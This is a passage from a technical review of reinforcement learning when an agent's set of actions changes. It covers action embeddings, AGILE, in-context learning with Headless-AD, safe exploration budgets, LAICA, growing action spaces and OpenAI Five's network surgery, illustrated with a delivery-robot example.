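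The third alternative trained an ordinary policy with one output per training action. At test time, it replaced the action this policy chose with the new action whose vector was closest. It did very well in training, where no action needed replacing, but badly with new actions. If the robot's policy chooses the ramp, but the only routes now open are the lift and a level gallery that takes 9 minutes, the gallery is closer to the ramp, at a distance of 4 compared with 9.5 for the lift. The robot therefore takes the gallery, which is worth 1, instead of the lift, which is worth 8. The substitution gives differences in steepness as much weight as differences in minutes, while a learned scoring function can ignore whatever doesn't affect the reward.

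### How performance falls with distance from the training actions

To test how far this generalization extends, Jain and colleagues generated 7,566 CREATE tools at 3-degree intervals and trained policies on 762 that were at least 15 degrees apart. They then made the test progressively harder in three ways. They increased the minimum angle between each test tool and its most similar training tool, increased the minimum distance between their vectors, and raised the share of unseen tools in the set. Performance in three puzzles declined gradually as the test tools became less like the training tools. The encoder had trained on all the tools in this experiment, so the decline probably came from the policy.

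The experiments that mix familiar and unseen tools come closest to adding a lift beside a ramp the robot already knows. But the reported results measure how well the agent did, not how often it chose the new tools, so the decline in performance doesn't show whether the policy chose them too rarely or too often.

A harder test used classes of tool that were missing from training. The policy learned with ramps, trampolines, balls, see-saws, cannons and buckets, then was tested with triangles, levers, fans, conveyor belts and funnels. The gap between training and test performance grew, but the agents still had reasonable success in three puzzles. The result somewhat overstates how well the policy would handle an unforeseen class of tool, because the researchers chose the best version by trying candidates on other tools from the test classes, which engineers can't do when they don't know what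 kind of tool will be added next.

In the same experiment with shapes, policies trained on domes, rectangles, capsules, triangles, arches and spheres did poorly with cylinders, cubes, cones and other new types. Jain and colleagues suggest that about six types were too few to learn from. The encoder had grouped the unseen types into clear clusters, so the policy could tell them apart, but it probably had no experience of how shapes in those parts of the vector space affect a tower. Its scores there were extrapolations, like the Q-values of untried actions, and a better description alone would not have corrected them.

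Even an imperfect score can save a lot of training. In one CREATE puzzle, an agent that started from scratch on a new set of tools needed about 3 million steps to match what the trained policy achieved with no further training. An ordinary policy with a fresh final layer needed over 1 million. These figures exclude the trained policy's own 60 million steps in CREATE, as many as 20 restarts from scratch would take. They also exclude the recordings, about 51,000 ball paths for a set of 50 tools. The method is therefore worthwhile when the action set changes often. When Jain and colleagues continued training their own policy on the new tools, it improved quickly, so its initial ranking had been imperfect.

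### When an action's value depends on the other actions

The 2020 policy scores each action separately. For any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi(a|s,\mathcal{A})}{\pi(b|s,\mathcal{A})} = e^{F(c_a,\,g(s)) - F(c_b,\,g(s))},$$

and no other action appears on the right-hand side. Adding an action can't change the odds between two old ones in the same state, even if it changes which of them is better.

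*Know Your Action Set* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of hanging a picture, where a nail is useful only if there is also a hammer. Suppose the nail earns a reward of 10 with a hammer and 0 without one, an adhesive hook always earns 6, and half of all toolboxes contain a hammer. The nail earns 5 on average, so a policy that can't take the rest of the toolbox into account does best by always using the hook, which earns 6. A policy that uses the nail when there is a hammer and the hook when there isn't averages 8.

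Their design, AGILE, makes the available actions part of the state. It joins each action's vector to the state and passes all the resulting vectors through a graph attention network, which computes a weight for every pair of actions. The weight determines how much one action contributes to the updated vector of the other, so a hammer can leave a strong trace in the vector of a nail. AGILE then averages the updated vectors $c^R$ of all $K$ actions into a summary and scores each action from three inputs:

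$$u_a = f\big(c^R_a,\, s,\, \bar c^R\big), \qquad \bar c^R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} c^R_i$$

The score can be used as a logit or a Q-value. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of actions, so 25 tools need 625 weights if each tool is also paired with itself.

One test was a maze with two rivers of lava. An agent that stepped into the lava died unless it dug the lava away in the next step. Each river required its own digging skill, which was available only in some episodes, so the agent had to know which skills it had before stepping in. Every method learned to reach the goal, but those without information about the action set, including the 2020 policy, always took the long way around.

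In a modified version of CREATE, most tools worked only in contact with an activator, such as fire for a cannon. Each episode offered 23 ordinary tools and 2 of the 5 activators. The researchers trained on 1,098 ordinary tools and tested on 507 others, and AGILE beat the 2020 policy on both sets. All five activators were available in training, so the test required the policy to match new tools to familiar activators. It doesn't show how the policy would handle a new kind of activator.

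AGILE also did best at recommending lists of six items from 20 to simulated users who preferred items from the same main category but different subcategories. None of the 250 test items had appeared in training. AGILE's lead was smaller in a test based on data from a real recommender, where 30 of the 58 test items had appeared in training.

Jain and colleagues tested which part of the design mattered by comparing AGILE with versions that scored each action from its original vector and a summary of the action set. AGILE beat these versions by 30% to 50% in CREATE, where each tool works with particular other tools, and by 5% to 20% in the simpler tests. Computing the relations between actions without using the state lowered performance in the maze and in CREATE. The attention weights mostly made sense. For example, when the agent placed a spring, the spring's attention weights were high for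 tools that a spring can activate, such as a trampoline.

The effect of adding an action is harder to predict with AGILE than with the 2020 policy. With the 2020 policy, engineers can compute the new action's logit in a given state and know that the old logits will stay the same. With AGILE, the new action's vector feeds into every other action's score. Adding a hammer should raise the score of a nail, but adding an unfamiliar tool could also change the scores of unrelated actions. Mu, Shen and Shu's web agent has a similar weakness because its prompt includes the list of actions.

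### What the recordings have to contain

In all these designs, the policy can score a new action only after someone has described or observed it. Jain and colleagues (2020) assumed the recordings were already available, because how to obtain them differs by field. Jain's 2024 dissertation, *Decision Making in Complex Action Spaces*, includes both projects and keeps this assumption.

Collecting 1,024 recordings of each action may be impractical outside a simulator. With only a few recordings, an action's vector may depend heavily on chance. For example, if one ball hits the top of a ramp and another hits its underside, their paths may differ more than those of two balls that hit different ramps. AGLO, a method from 2025, trains its encoder to produce vectors that distinguish actions after few observations, and it trains the policy on synthetic action vectors as well as real ones. On several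 benchmarks, it used new actions significantly better than earlier methods did. The synthetic vectors presumably give the policy practice with a wider range of inputs, but they can't supply information about an action that the observations missed.

More recordings don't help either if they leave out something that affects the reward. In the 2020 product recommender, the probability that a user clicks on product $i$ is

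$$p_{\text{click}} = f(c_i \cdot v_{\text{user}} + \mu_i),$$

where $v_{\text{user}}$ describes the user's tastes and $\mu_i$ is a constant that makes some products more popular than others. The agent gets $c_i$ but not $\mu_i$. If two new products have the same vector, the policy has to score them equally, even if one is far more popular. When Jain and colleagues added $\mu_i$ to the vectors, every method did better with both training products and new ones. They kept it hidden in their main tests because a real shop can't observe everything that makes people click.

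CREATE was a favourable case because its recordings show how tools deflect a ball, which is what the puzzles require. In the stacking task, pictures of a shape are less direct evidence of how it will behave in a tower. The stacking agents sometimes began with a pyramid, which is tall but a poor base for the next shape.

In *A²-VLA*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) automate both observing a new tool and choosing what to record. An AI agent running on the language model GPT-6 Astra builds a simulated copy of the tool from camera images. It picks the part it expects to do the work, such as the tip of a hook, and adapts a known movement to that part in simulation. If the attempt fails, it tries another part or orientation. It then passes 12 numbers describing the working part's position and orientation to a policy that controls a real robot.

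The policy learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than from rewards. The robot uses the tool it is given, so the experiment tests how well the policy uses new tools, not how it ranks them. The table shows success rates averaged over three tasks: moving a ring with a hook, cutting sand and lifting a plate.

| Method | Tools from the demonstrations | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without information about the tool | 22.0% | 4.7% |
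| Language-model agent controlling the robot directly | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Policy with the agent's first description | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| Policy with a description revised in simulation | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| Policy with a description by humans | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Revising the description in simulation raised success with new tools from 22.0% to 35.3%, and human descriptions raised it to 47.3%, so the choice of what to record still limited the agent's results. Zhou and colleagues note that the policy may not follow a correct description, and that some new tools require more than adapting a known movement.

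The agent also did better with new tools when it had learned from a wider variety of known ones. In simulated tests of the ring task, it used between one and five known tools to work out which features to record. With one, success with new tools averaged 56.2% but ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the tool. With five, the average was 81.3%, and the agent's descriptions worked at least 78.7% of the time for every new tool.

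## Learning what a new action does by trying it in context

The policies in the previous section need recordings or a description of an action before they can score it. A policy can also start with no information about a new action, try it, and revise the action's value based on the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this by changing the network's weights. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the weights stay fixed, and the network's input includes a growing record of its own actions and their results, called the *context*.

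### Distilling a learning algorithm

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network to imitate how other agents learn. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each agent's complete history, from its first random attempts to its final skill. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict every action in these histories by minimizing

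$$-\sum_n \sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big).$$

Here $n$ indexes the histories, $o_t$ is the agent's observation at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ contains all earlier observations, actions and rewards. The agents in the histories keep improving, so to predict their next action, the model has to infer what they have learned so far and how they will use it.

In one test, a model had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9×9 room. There are 6,561 such tasks, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. With its weights frozen, the model reached nearly optimal performance on mostly unseen tasks. It needed a context of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. Another model, trained only on the histories of fully trained experts, failed to learn in most environments.

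The keys and doors moved between tasks, but actions such as "left" always had the same effect. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when those effects change. Algorithm Distillation (AD) uses an ordinary output layer, so training ties each output position to a particular effect. When the researchers reordered the actions without adding any, the model's success rate fell. Training on reordered action sets didn't help. Adding actions required replacing the output layer and retraining.

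### Removing everything the model knows about an action

Sinii and colleagues' alternative, Headless-AD, represents each action by a random vector instead of giving it a position in an output layer. The researchers draw new vectors at every training step, so the model can't learn what any particular vector means. It has to infer what each action does from the context, which records what happened after the agent took that action.

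At test time, each action gets one random vector and keeps it. The input begins with a list of the vectors of all available actions, followed by the history. The model outputs a vector $\hat e$, and the dot product of $\hat e$ with an action's vector $e_a$ serves as that action's logit. The agent either samples from the resulting softmax or takes the action with the highest logit. Training minimizes a *contrastive loss*, which raises the logit of the action $a^*$ in the history relative to all the others:

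$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(\hat e \cdot e_{a^*}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A}\exp(\hat e \cdot e_a/\tau)}\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences between dot products affect the loss.

The random vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. This lets the model raise one action's logit without changing the rest. If the vectors for the lift and the stairs had a dot product of 0.5 instead, moving the output 4 units along the lift's vector would also add 2 to the stairs' logit. However, there can't be more actions than the space has dimensions, because that is the maximum number of directions that can all be perpendicular to each other.

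### How one trial changes the value

A random vector contains no information about the action, but the model still has to give an untried action some probability. It learns what probability to assign from the algorithm it imitates. In the simplest experiments, that algorithm was *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each action, draws one number from each range and takes the action with the highest draw.

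Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. The ramp has worked 8 times out of 10, and the lift is new. If Thompson sampling starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, it has a 25% chance of choosing the lift. If the ramp had worked only once in 10 tries, the chance would be 83%. The lift's initial probability of being chosen therefore depends on how well the alternatives have worked, and it is the same whether the lift goes to the upper floor or to the basement.

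After the first ride, the robot starts to treat the lift differently in the two buildings. In the 8-out-of-10 case, the probability of choosing the lift rises from 25% to 42% if the robot arrives on time and drops to 8% if it doesn't. None of the mechanisms in the earlier sections can make this adjustment without further training or a better description. A model that imitates Thompson sampling well should behave roughly the same way.

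How readily a model tries new actions depends partly on its designers' choices. Sinii and colleagues chose their model's settings, such as its size and learning rate, to maximize the sum of its final return and the share of available actions it tried.

### Tests with more actions and different ones

The first tests used *bandits*, tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options (arms), each with its own chance of giving a reward. Headless-AD trained on 10,000 bandits with 4 to 20 arms and then played bandits with up to 50 arms for 300 steps each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and Thompson sampling scores 1, it scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50. Sinii and colleagues also trained a separate AD model for each number of arms, and Headless-AD matched or beat these models, most clearly on the larger sets of arms.

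In the second test, the agent had to find an invisible goal on a grid. Each action was a sequence of three steps, each going up, down, left, right or nowhere, which gives 125 actions. Headless-AD trained on 50 of them. The researchers tested it on those 50, the same 50 reordered, 50 unseen actions, all 75 unseen actions, and the full 125. Averaged over these sets, Headless-AD reached the goal 87% of the time, with similar results on each. AD did well on its original actions but much worse on the reordered and unseen ones. For the sets of 75 and 125, the researchers retrained AD from scratch, and Headless-AD still did better.

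The random split made the test easier than it sounds because, away from the walls, the 125 sequences lead to only 25 different endpoints, so most unseen actions had the same effect as some training action. Sinii and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the training actions moved the agent 0, 1 or 3 cells and the test actions moved it 2. Performance dropped slightly but stayed well above random and above AD's.

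If the list at the start of the input always gave the 50 training actions in the same order, the model could also have learned what each action does from its position, despite the random vectors. Its stable performance on the reordered set suggests that it didn't rely on position.

The researchers also removed parts of the design one at a time. The table shows the bandit scores (on the same scale as before), the success rate on the grid, and the average number of actions the model tried in each environment.

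| Version | Bandits, 20 arms | Bandits, 50 arms | Arms tried | Grid | Grid actions tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.97 | 1.02 | 19 | 0.87 | 57 |
| No list of available actions | 0.91 | 0.55 | 22 | 0.83 | 55 |
| Random vectors not at right angles | 0.85 | 0.52 | 24 | 0.81 | 56 |
| Squared error instead of contrastive loss | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.25 | 70 |

With squared error, the best output is a weighted average of the action vectors, where each weight is the probability that the imitated agent takes that action. The action nearest to this average is the most probable one, so the model rarely explores. This explains why it tried only two arms in the bandits, but not why it tried every action on the grid and still did no better than chance.

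Even the full model left many actions untried. The grid sets contained 70 actions on average, and it tried 57. In the bandits, it tried about 19 arms from test sets of up to 50. Skipping arms can be sensible, since finding one good arm early may yield more reward than testing all 50.

These results don't settle how the model would treat a lift that opens halfway through a day of deliveries. Sinii and colleagues kept the action set constant during each test and started with an empty context. The 50 training actions had also lost their old vectors, so even in the test with all 125 actions, they were as unfamiliar to the model as the 75 new ones. A delivery robot, by contrast, would have a long record of using the ramp and none of using the lift.

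### Larger and more varied tasks

Later work has mostly made the tasks more varied rather than the action sets larger. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, generated tasks in which both the rewards and the effects of every action are random. Action 3 in one task is unrelated to action 3 in another, so the model gains little in training from associating an action with a fixed effect. They found that the model had to train on at least 10,000 different tasks before it could learn new ones. With fewer, it tried to recognize which training task it was in. This may be why reordering the actions in AD's training data hadn't been enough, although the two studies differ in many other ways. Models that generalized more widely also took longer to adapt, so a policy that assumes less about its actions may need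 more trials to learn what they do.

Wang and colleagues used abstract tables of states and actions as tasks. Progress has been slower on richer tasks, such as controlling simulated robots. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a single AD model across several domains. According to *Vintix II* (2026), that model did well on its training tasks but remained limited on unseen ones. *Vintix II* replaced AD with a method that predicts good actions directly from past interactions, and the new model did substantially better on unseen tasks.

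The strongest evidence outside toy tasks comes from language models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The agent has up to eight inputs, such as directions and clicks, and *Sensi* (2026) notes that it has to discover what each one does. The score also depends on how many actions the agent takes. An agent that needs twice as many as the median human earns a quarter of the credit (*Explore Before You Solve*, 2026).

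Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that these models could tell which action had caused a change but failed to turn that into a general rule. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. As with AD, learning depended heavily on how much of its history the model could still access. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

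GPT-6 Astra's scores show that a model can learn unfamiliar controls by using them, in settings well beyond bandits and grids. *Explore Before You Solve* showed that blind strategies can complete all 25 public games, but Astra's scores come from a separate, semi-private set, and blind search would be unlikely to use fewer actions than humans. The scores don't isolate the value of a new action, because they cover the whole game and a language model already has expectations about what a directional input does. The games also have a reset button, and they are deterministic, so a single trial reveals an action's effect in that situation.

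### When a trial does harm

A delivery robot can't undo dropping a parcel down a lift shaft. If it has a 25% chance of taking the lift on each delivery until its first ride, it has a 94% chance of taking it within ten deliveries. Sinii and colleagues warn that their model might perform harmful actions before it learns that they are inappropriate.

In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the damage by counting each mistake against a budget. Their agents take the remaining budget as an input. In one task, a 9×9 grid contained 25 invisible obstacles, and the agent used 1 point of its budget each time it stepped on one. The agents learned to avoid obstacles by hitting them, and nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. Only the places were unfamiliar, since the actions kept their meanings, but an agent learning an unfamiliar action may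 also have to make mistakes to learn. A budget works when the agent can make several small mistakes safely, but no useful budget allows a trial that could destroy the robot.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a correction to AD that makes actions with a high predicted cost $\hat c$ less likely:

$$\pi_\lambda(a|h) \propto \pi(a|h)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(h,a)}$$

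The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises after each episode that exceeds the budget, so it has no effect during the first episode. On four simulated driving and running tasks, the corrected agents still exceeded their budgets in about 14% to 18% of episodes. On the task with a four-legged robot and a hidden speed limit, the corrected agent exceeded the budget about half as often as plain AD, but by twice as much each time.

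The correction is even less reliable for a new action. Suppose that without the correction the robot would take the lift 25% of the time and the ramp otherwise, $\lambda$ is 2, and the ramp's predicted cost is 0. A predicted cost of 1 for the lift reduces its probability to 4%, while a cost of 0 leaves it at 25%. Kwon and colleagues note that their model learns to predict costs only from actions the imitated agent took. The lift's predicted cost is therefore an extrapolation, with the same weaknesses as the Q-value of an untried action.

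Another agent or a person can take the risk of trying the new action instead. Laskin and colleagues put part of another agent's history into AD's context before the model had acted, and the better that agent's policy was, the faster the model became nearly optimal. Technicians could ride the lift themselves and put their records into the robot's context, provided that the model can use records of new actions as well as it uses records of familiar ones. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots whose controllers turn the same command into different movements. The policy reads a record of commands and the movements that followed. Because this record can come from a different task, engineers can collect it in a setting where a wrong movement does little damage.

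## Continued training as the action set grows

A model that learns in context keeps its weights fixed. If engineers can continue training the delivery robot after the lift opens, experience can correct a wrong first estimate of the lift. That estimate still affects how soon the robot tries the lift and how badly it performs in the meantime.

### Actions that arrive in batches

*Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) defines a *lifelong Markov decision process*, in which the agent receives a batch of new actions at the start of some episodes and keeps all the old ones. Each action has a vector in a hidden space (for example, the direction and length of a move), but the agent sees only a label. Rewards depend only on the state.

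If new actions had nothing in common with old ones, experience with the old ones would be no help. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that actions with nearby vectors have similar effects:

$$\lVert P(s'|s,e_i) - P(s'|s,e_j)\rVert_1 \le \rho\,\lVert e_i - e_j\rVert_1$$

Here $P(s'|s,e)$ is the probability that an action with vector $e$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\rho$ limits how quickly effects change with distance. Akkerman and colleagues placed a similar condition on Q-values, while this one applies only to the effects of actions.

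The assumption limits how much an agent can lose by not having every possible action. Let $v^*$ be the best return with all the actions in the hidden space and $v_k$ the best return with those available after $k$ batches. Then

$$v^* - v_k \le \frac{\gamma\,\rho\,\epsilon_k}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R_{\max},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. The theorem's wording defines $\epsilon_k$ by distances among the available actions, but its proof needs the largest distance from any possible action to the nearest available one. The proof takes the ideal policy and replaces each of its actions with the nearest available one. Each replacement shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most $\rho\epsilon_k$, and the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ add up the consequences over time.

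With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\rho = 1$, $\epsilon_k = 0.05$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 4.5. Returns in this case lie between −10 and 10, so the gap can't exceed 20. A loss nearly as large as the bound is possible even with such close substitutes. Suppose the ideal action earns 1 point per step forever, while its substitute earns the same but has a 2.5% chance at each step of dropping the robot into a pit, where it loses 1 point per step forever. The gap is then 3.7. The bound is much looser in tasks where the robot can correct a small deviation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in one of the experiments, and the other values unchanged, the bound is 495, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 200.

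A new batch of actions can't lower the best achievable return, because the agent could ignore them, and it can't raise that return by more than the bound. If batches keep coming from every part of the hidden space, $\epsilon_k$ shrinks to zero and later batches add less and less. These results concern the best possible policies, and the agent's current policy can still get worse when a batch arrives.

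### Fitting the action map before the policy

The algorithm of Chandak and colleagues, LAICA, keeps the two-part policy of their earlier work on learned embeddings: one part picks a vector $\hat e$, and a map $\hat\phi$ turns it into a softmax over the available actions. Only the map depends on how many actions there are. When a batch arrives, LAICA proceeds in four steps:

1. It keeps all existing weights and adds a row of weights to the map for each new action.
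2. The agent acts at random for a while and records which action led from which state to which.
3. Supervised learning refits the map to these records.
4. The map then stays fixed while a policy gradient method improves the part that outputs vectors.

As in the earlier work, the map learns to recover each action from a vector that a network $q$ computes from the states before and after it. Training now maximizes

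$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \hat\phi(a|\hat e)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat e|s,s')\,\|\,p(\hat e)\big).$$

The first term is the earlier objective, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the vectors close to a normal distribution $p$. The formula does not use rewards from the task, so this step usually needs far less data than reinforcement learning.

A new action's probability after the refit therefore depends on what the action does. As with the learned embeddings, a lift to the upper floor should be close to the ramp, and a lift to the basement should not. If the ramp has a logit of 5 and the stairs 3, a lift that also gets 5 would have a probability of 47%, the same as the ramp. LAICA could not distinguish a fast lift from a slow one that ends in the same place, unless the state includes the time. The assumption that rewards depend only on the state excludes such cases.

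Chandak and colleagues expect performance to drop just after a batch of new actions arrives, because the agent doesn't yet know when they are useful and may use them at the wrong moments. The softmax alone can cause such a drop, because the small probabilities of many new actions add up, as they did on the larger μRTS maps. LAICA refits the mapping before it improves the policy to make the drop smaller.

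If the map is inaccurate and the actions it recovers can differ in their effects from the true ones by up to $\delta_k$, the term $\rho\epsilon_k$ in the bound becomes $\rho\epsilon_k + \delta_k$. In the example, an error of 0.05 would double the bound to 9.

### Tests with five batches

Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA in a maze and on two recommendation tasks. The maze agent had eight actuators around it and could switch each one on or off, giving 256 possible actions. One recommender suggested video tutorials from a set of 1,498, and its users were simulated from 29 million recorded clicks. The other suggested tools in a media editing program from a set of 1,843, and its users were simulated from 1.75 billion clicks. In each task, the researchers divided the actions at random into five equal batches and released the batches one after another. After each change, LAICA refit its map using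 500 random episodes in the maze and 2,000 in the recommendation tasks.

One baseline started from scratch after every batch of new actions. The other kept its network, added outputs for the new actions and continued training. The better of two versions of LAICA did almost twice as well as either baseline on all three tasks. The baseline with added outputs preserved its existing policy but gained little from the new actions, and it failed in some maze runs.

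LAICA was already ahead before the first addition because action vectors speed up learning even when the action set is fixed, so its lead can't come entirely from handling new actions better. Adding actions in random batches also made the new ones resemble the old ones. In the maze, opposite actuators cancel out, so if all eight are equally strong, the 256 combinations produce only 81 different moves. Chandak and colleagues don't expect the method to work well when new actions are unrelated to earlier ones, such as products in a new category.

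### Actions that are only sometimes available

Actions that are sometimes unavailable pose a different problem from actions added after training. In *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*, Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) study agents with a fixed set of actions, of which a random subset is available at each step. In online advertising, for example, an advert becomes unavailable when its campaign runs out of money. The chance that an action is available may depend on the current state but not on anything earlier.

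Boutilier and colleagues prove that when a random subset of actions is available at each step, the best policy ranks the actions in each state and takes the highest-ranked one available. An action's Q-value doesn't depend on which other actions are available at that moment, because the next step has a new random subset. In AGILE's toolbox example, by contrast, the agent kept the same tools for the whole task, so the value of a nail depended on whether there was a hammer.

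As with any mask, the maximum in the Q-learning target must cover only the actions available in the next state. Q-learning then still finds the correct values when actions are occasionally unavailable, because the agent can try those actions often enough to learn their values, which it can't do with locked actions.

An action's availability in one state also affects the value of actions that lead to that state. In an example by Boutilier and colleagues, an agent earns 0.5 per step by staying where it is. It can also earn 0.5 by going to a second state, where the action "down" earns 0 and "up" earns 1. Both actions return it to the first state, but "up" is available only with probability $p$. Going back and forth earns $(0.5+p)/2$ per step on average, so the agent should stay if $p$ is below 0.5. An agent that plans as if "up" were always available will go even then. At $p = 0.2$, it earns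 an average of 0.35 per step instead of 0.5.

In the same example, an agent trained with "up" locked throughout learns to stay in the first state. Once "up" is permanently available, going back and forth earns 0.75 per step, but a greedy agent still never leaves the first state because it learned the value of going before the change. It therefore never uses "up", even if it ranks that action correctly. Continued training can correct the value of going only if the agent explores again.

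### Adding actions as a curriculum

Designers sometimes hold actions back on purpose. With a few coarse actions, an agent is more likely to stumble on a goal by chance, and finer actions can later improve how it gets there. In *Growing Action Spaces*, Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019) give each new action a *parent* in the smaller set, such as the most similar old action. The new action's value is the parent's value plus a learned difference:

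$$Q_{\ell+1}(s,a) = Q_\ell(s,\mathrm{parent}(a)) + \Delta_\ell(s,a)$$

The subscript $\ell$ numbers the action sets from smallest to largest. The difference $\Delta_\ell$ starts small, so the new action begins with roughly its parent's value. If the robot has learned that driving up the ramp at full speed has a value of 5, the value of driving up at half speed starts near 5.

In practice, Farquhar and colleagues let the difference take either sign. They reason that a larger set can't lower the best achievable value, which suggests it should be positive, but a particular new action can still be worse than its parent, as half speed would be if the robot then stalled on the ramp. They also train the value functions for all the sets at once, since a step taken with a coarse action is valid data for the larger sets too. The difference can therefore change before the agent first uses the new action.

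They tested this on two classic control tasks, Acrobot and Mountain Car. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, a penalty of 1 for failing to reach it within 500 steps, and a penalty for using force. Agents that had the finest action set from the start almost never found the goal and learned to use less force instead. Agents limited to coarser sets found the goal but used a lot of force. Agents with a growing set found the goal early and then learned a slower route that used less force.

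In larger tests, an agent commanded 50 to 95 units in StarCraft battles. At first, the whole army had to follow the same order. Later, the agent could give separate orders to two groups, and then to four. The parent of each order to a smaller group was the same order to the larger group it was split from. This agent consistently did better than agents trained from scratch with either one group or up to four.

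Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version without parents, in which each order's value was a common value for the state plus a separate score for that order. This version failed the most strikingly of all the variants they tested. They conclude that good starting values are critical, but add that the separate scores' competing effects on the network's shared layers may also have contributed to the failure.

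In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) do not base new actions on parent actions. Their network has an output for every action from the beginning, and a mask hides the finer actions until later. A new action therefore starts with whatever value its output produces from the shared layers. In a pendulum swing-up task, the values of masked actions were random at first but had a clear structure by the time the mask was removed. Seyde and colleagues call this a warm start, but they report accurate values only for the actions already in use. The masked actions' values may therefore have been a better starting point for training than random values without being accurate.

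The agents controlled simulated bodies with up to 38 adjustable parts. Each part began with two possible settings, and the number grew to three, five and then nine during training. On tasks that penalized forceful movements, these agents ended up performing better than agents that kept two settings throughout, and they explored better than agents that had nine throughout. The advantage was especially clear on tasks with a humanoid body. On robot-arm tasks, the initial two settings were too coarse, and the agents did well only after finer ones became available. Agents that grew from 9 to 65 settings did better on these tasks than agents that kept 9.

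In both projects, the designers knew how each new action related to the old ones. A force halfway between two familiar forces often has an effect between theirs. The robot's engineers can't assume anything similar about a lift beside a ramp, so giving the lift the ramp's value would be a guess.

### Adding actions to OpenAI Five

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe adding actions to a very large agent during training. The agent, OpenAI Five, learned the team game Dota 2 over ten months and beat the world champions in April 2019. During that time, the researchers also changed the game version, the agent's inputs and its network. They carried the trained weights over with a set of tools they call *surgery*, and performed more than twenty such operations.

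They warn against simply giving new weights random values. The noise spreads through the network and makes the agent play badly, and the resulting large gradients destroy what it has learned. Their standard for a change that leaves the inputs and actions alone is that the new policy $\hat\pi$ must act exactly like the old one:

$$\hat\pi(o) = \pi(o) \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

One way to widen a hidden layer is to give each new unit random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. The unit has no effect at first, but training can move its outgoing weights away from zero. If the incoming weights and bias were also zero, a ReLU unit would always output zero and could never learn.

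A new action can't fully meet this standard, because a policy that acts exactly as before gives the action a probability of zero, and policy gradient training then never samples it. Berner and colleagues accept an approximate match when a change to the action set rules out an exact one. In general, a higher starting probability reduces skill more at first, while a lower one delays learning. An agent on the scale of OpenAI Five could use a very low one. OpenAI Five trained on batches of one to three million time steps, so an action that was always available and had a probability of one in a million would still come up about one to three times per batch, whereas the delivery robot might not take its first ride for years.

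In December 2018, Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five control of "buyback", which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately. The agent's skill rating began to rise faster around that time, but the game version also changed within a week. The researchers rated all the agents in the final version of the game, which put earlier agents at a disadvantage, and they believe this contributed to the faster rise. We therefore can't tell from the rating how much buyback helped.

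OpenAI later trained a new agent from scratch with the final game, network and settings. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Restarting after each of twenty changes would have taken about 40 months by OpenAI's estimate, so surgery saved much time while the design was still changing. But OpenAI Five, which had been modified by surgery, levelled off at a lower skill than the new agent. Because so much else had changed during its training, the comparison doesn't show whether adding actions late was part of the reason.

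### Keeping old skills and exploring again

More recent work also measures what an agent forgets. The method of Pan and colleagues, which starts new outputs with random weights, otherwise follows much the same steps as LAICA. To protect the old outputs, it adds a penalty while it refits the map,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\sum_k F_k^j\,\big(w_k - w_k^j\big)^2,$$

where $w_k^j$ is the value of weight $k$ after task $j$ and $F_k^j$ measures how much that task depended on it. Important weights thus become harder to change.

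Pan and colleagues trained agents to cross an empty room with three, then five, then seven possible moves, and also in the reverse order. The table shows the average return over all three action sets after training and the *forward transfer*, which measures how much training on earlier sets helped with later ones before the agent had trained on them.

| Method | Return, growing set | Transfer, growing set | Return, shrinking set | Transfer, shrinking set |
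|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
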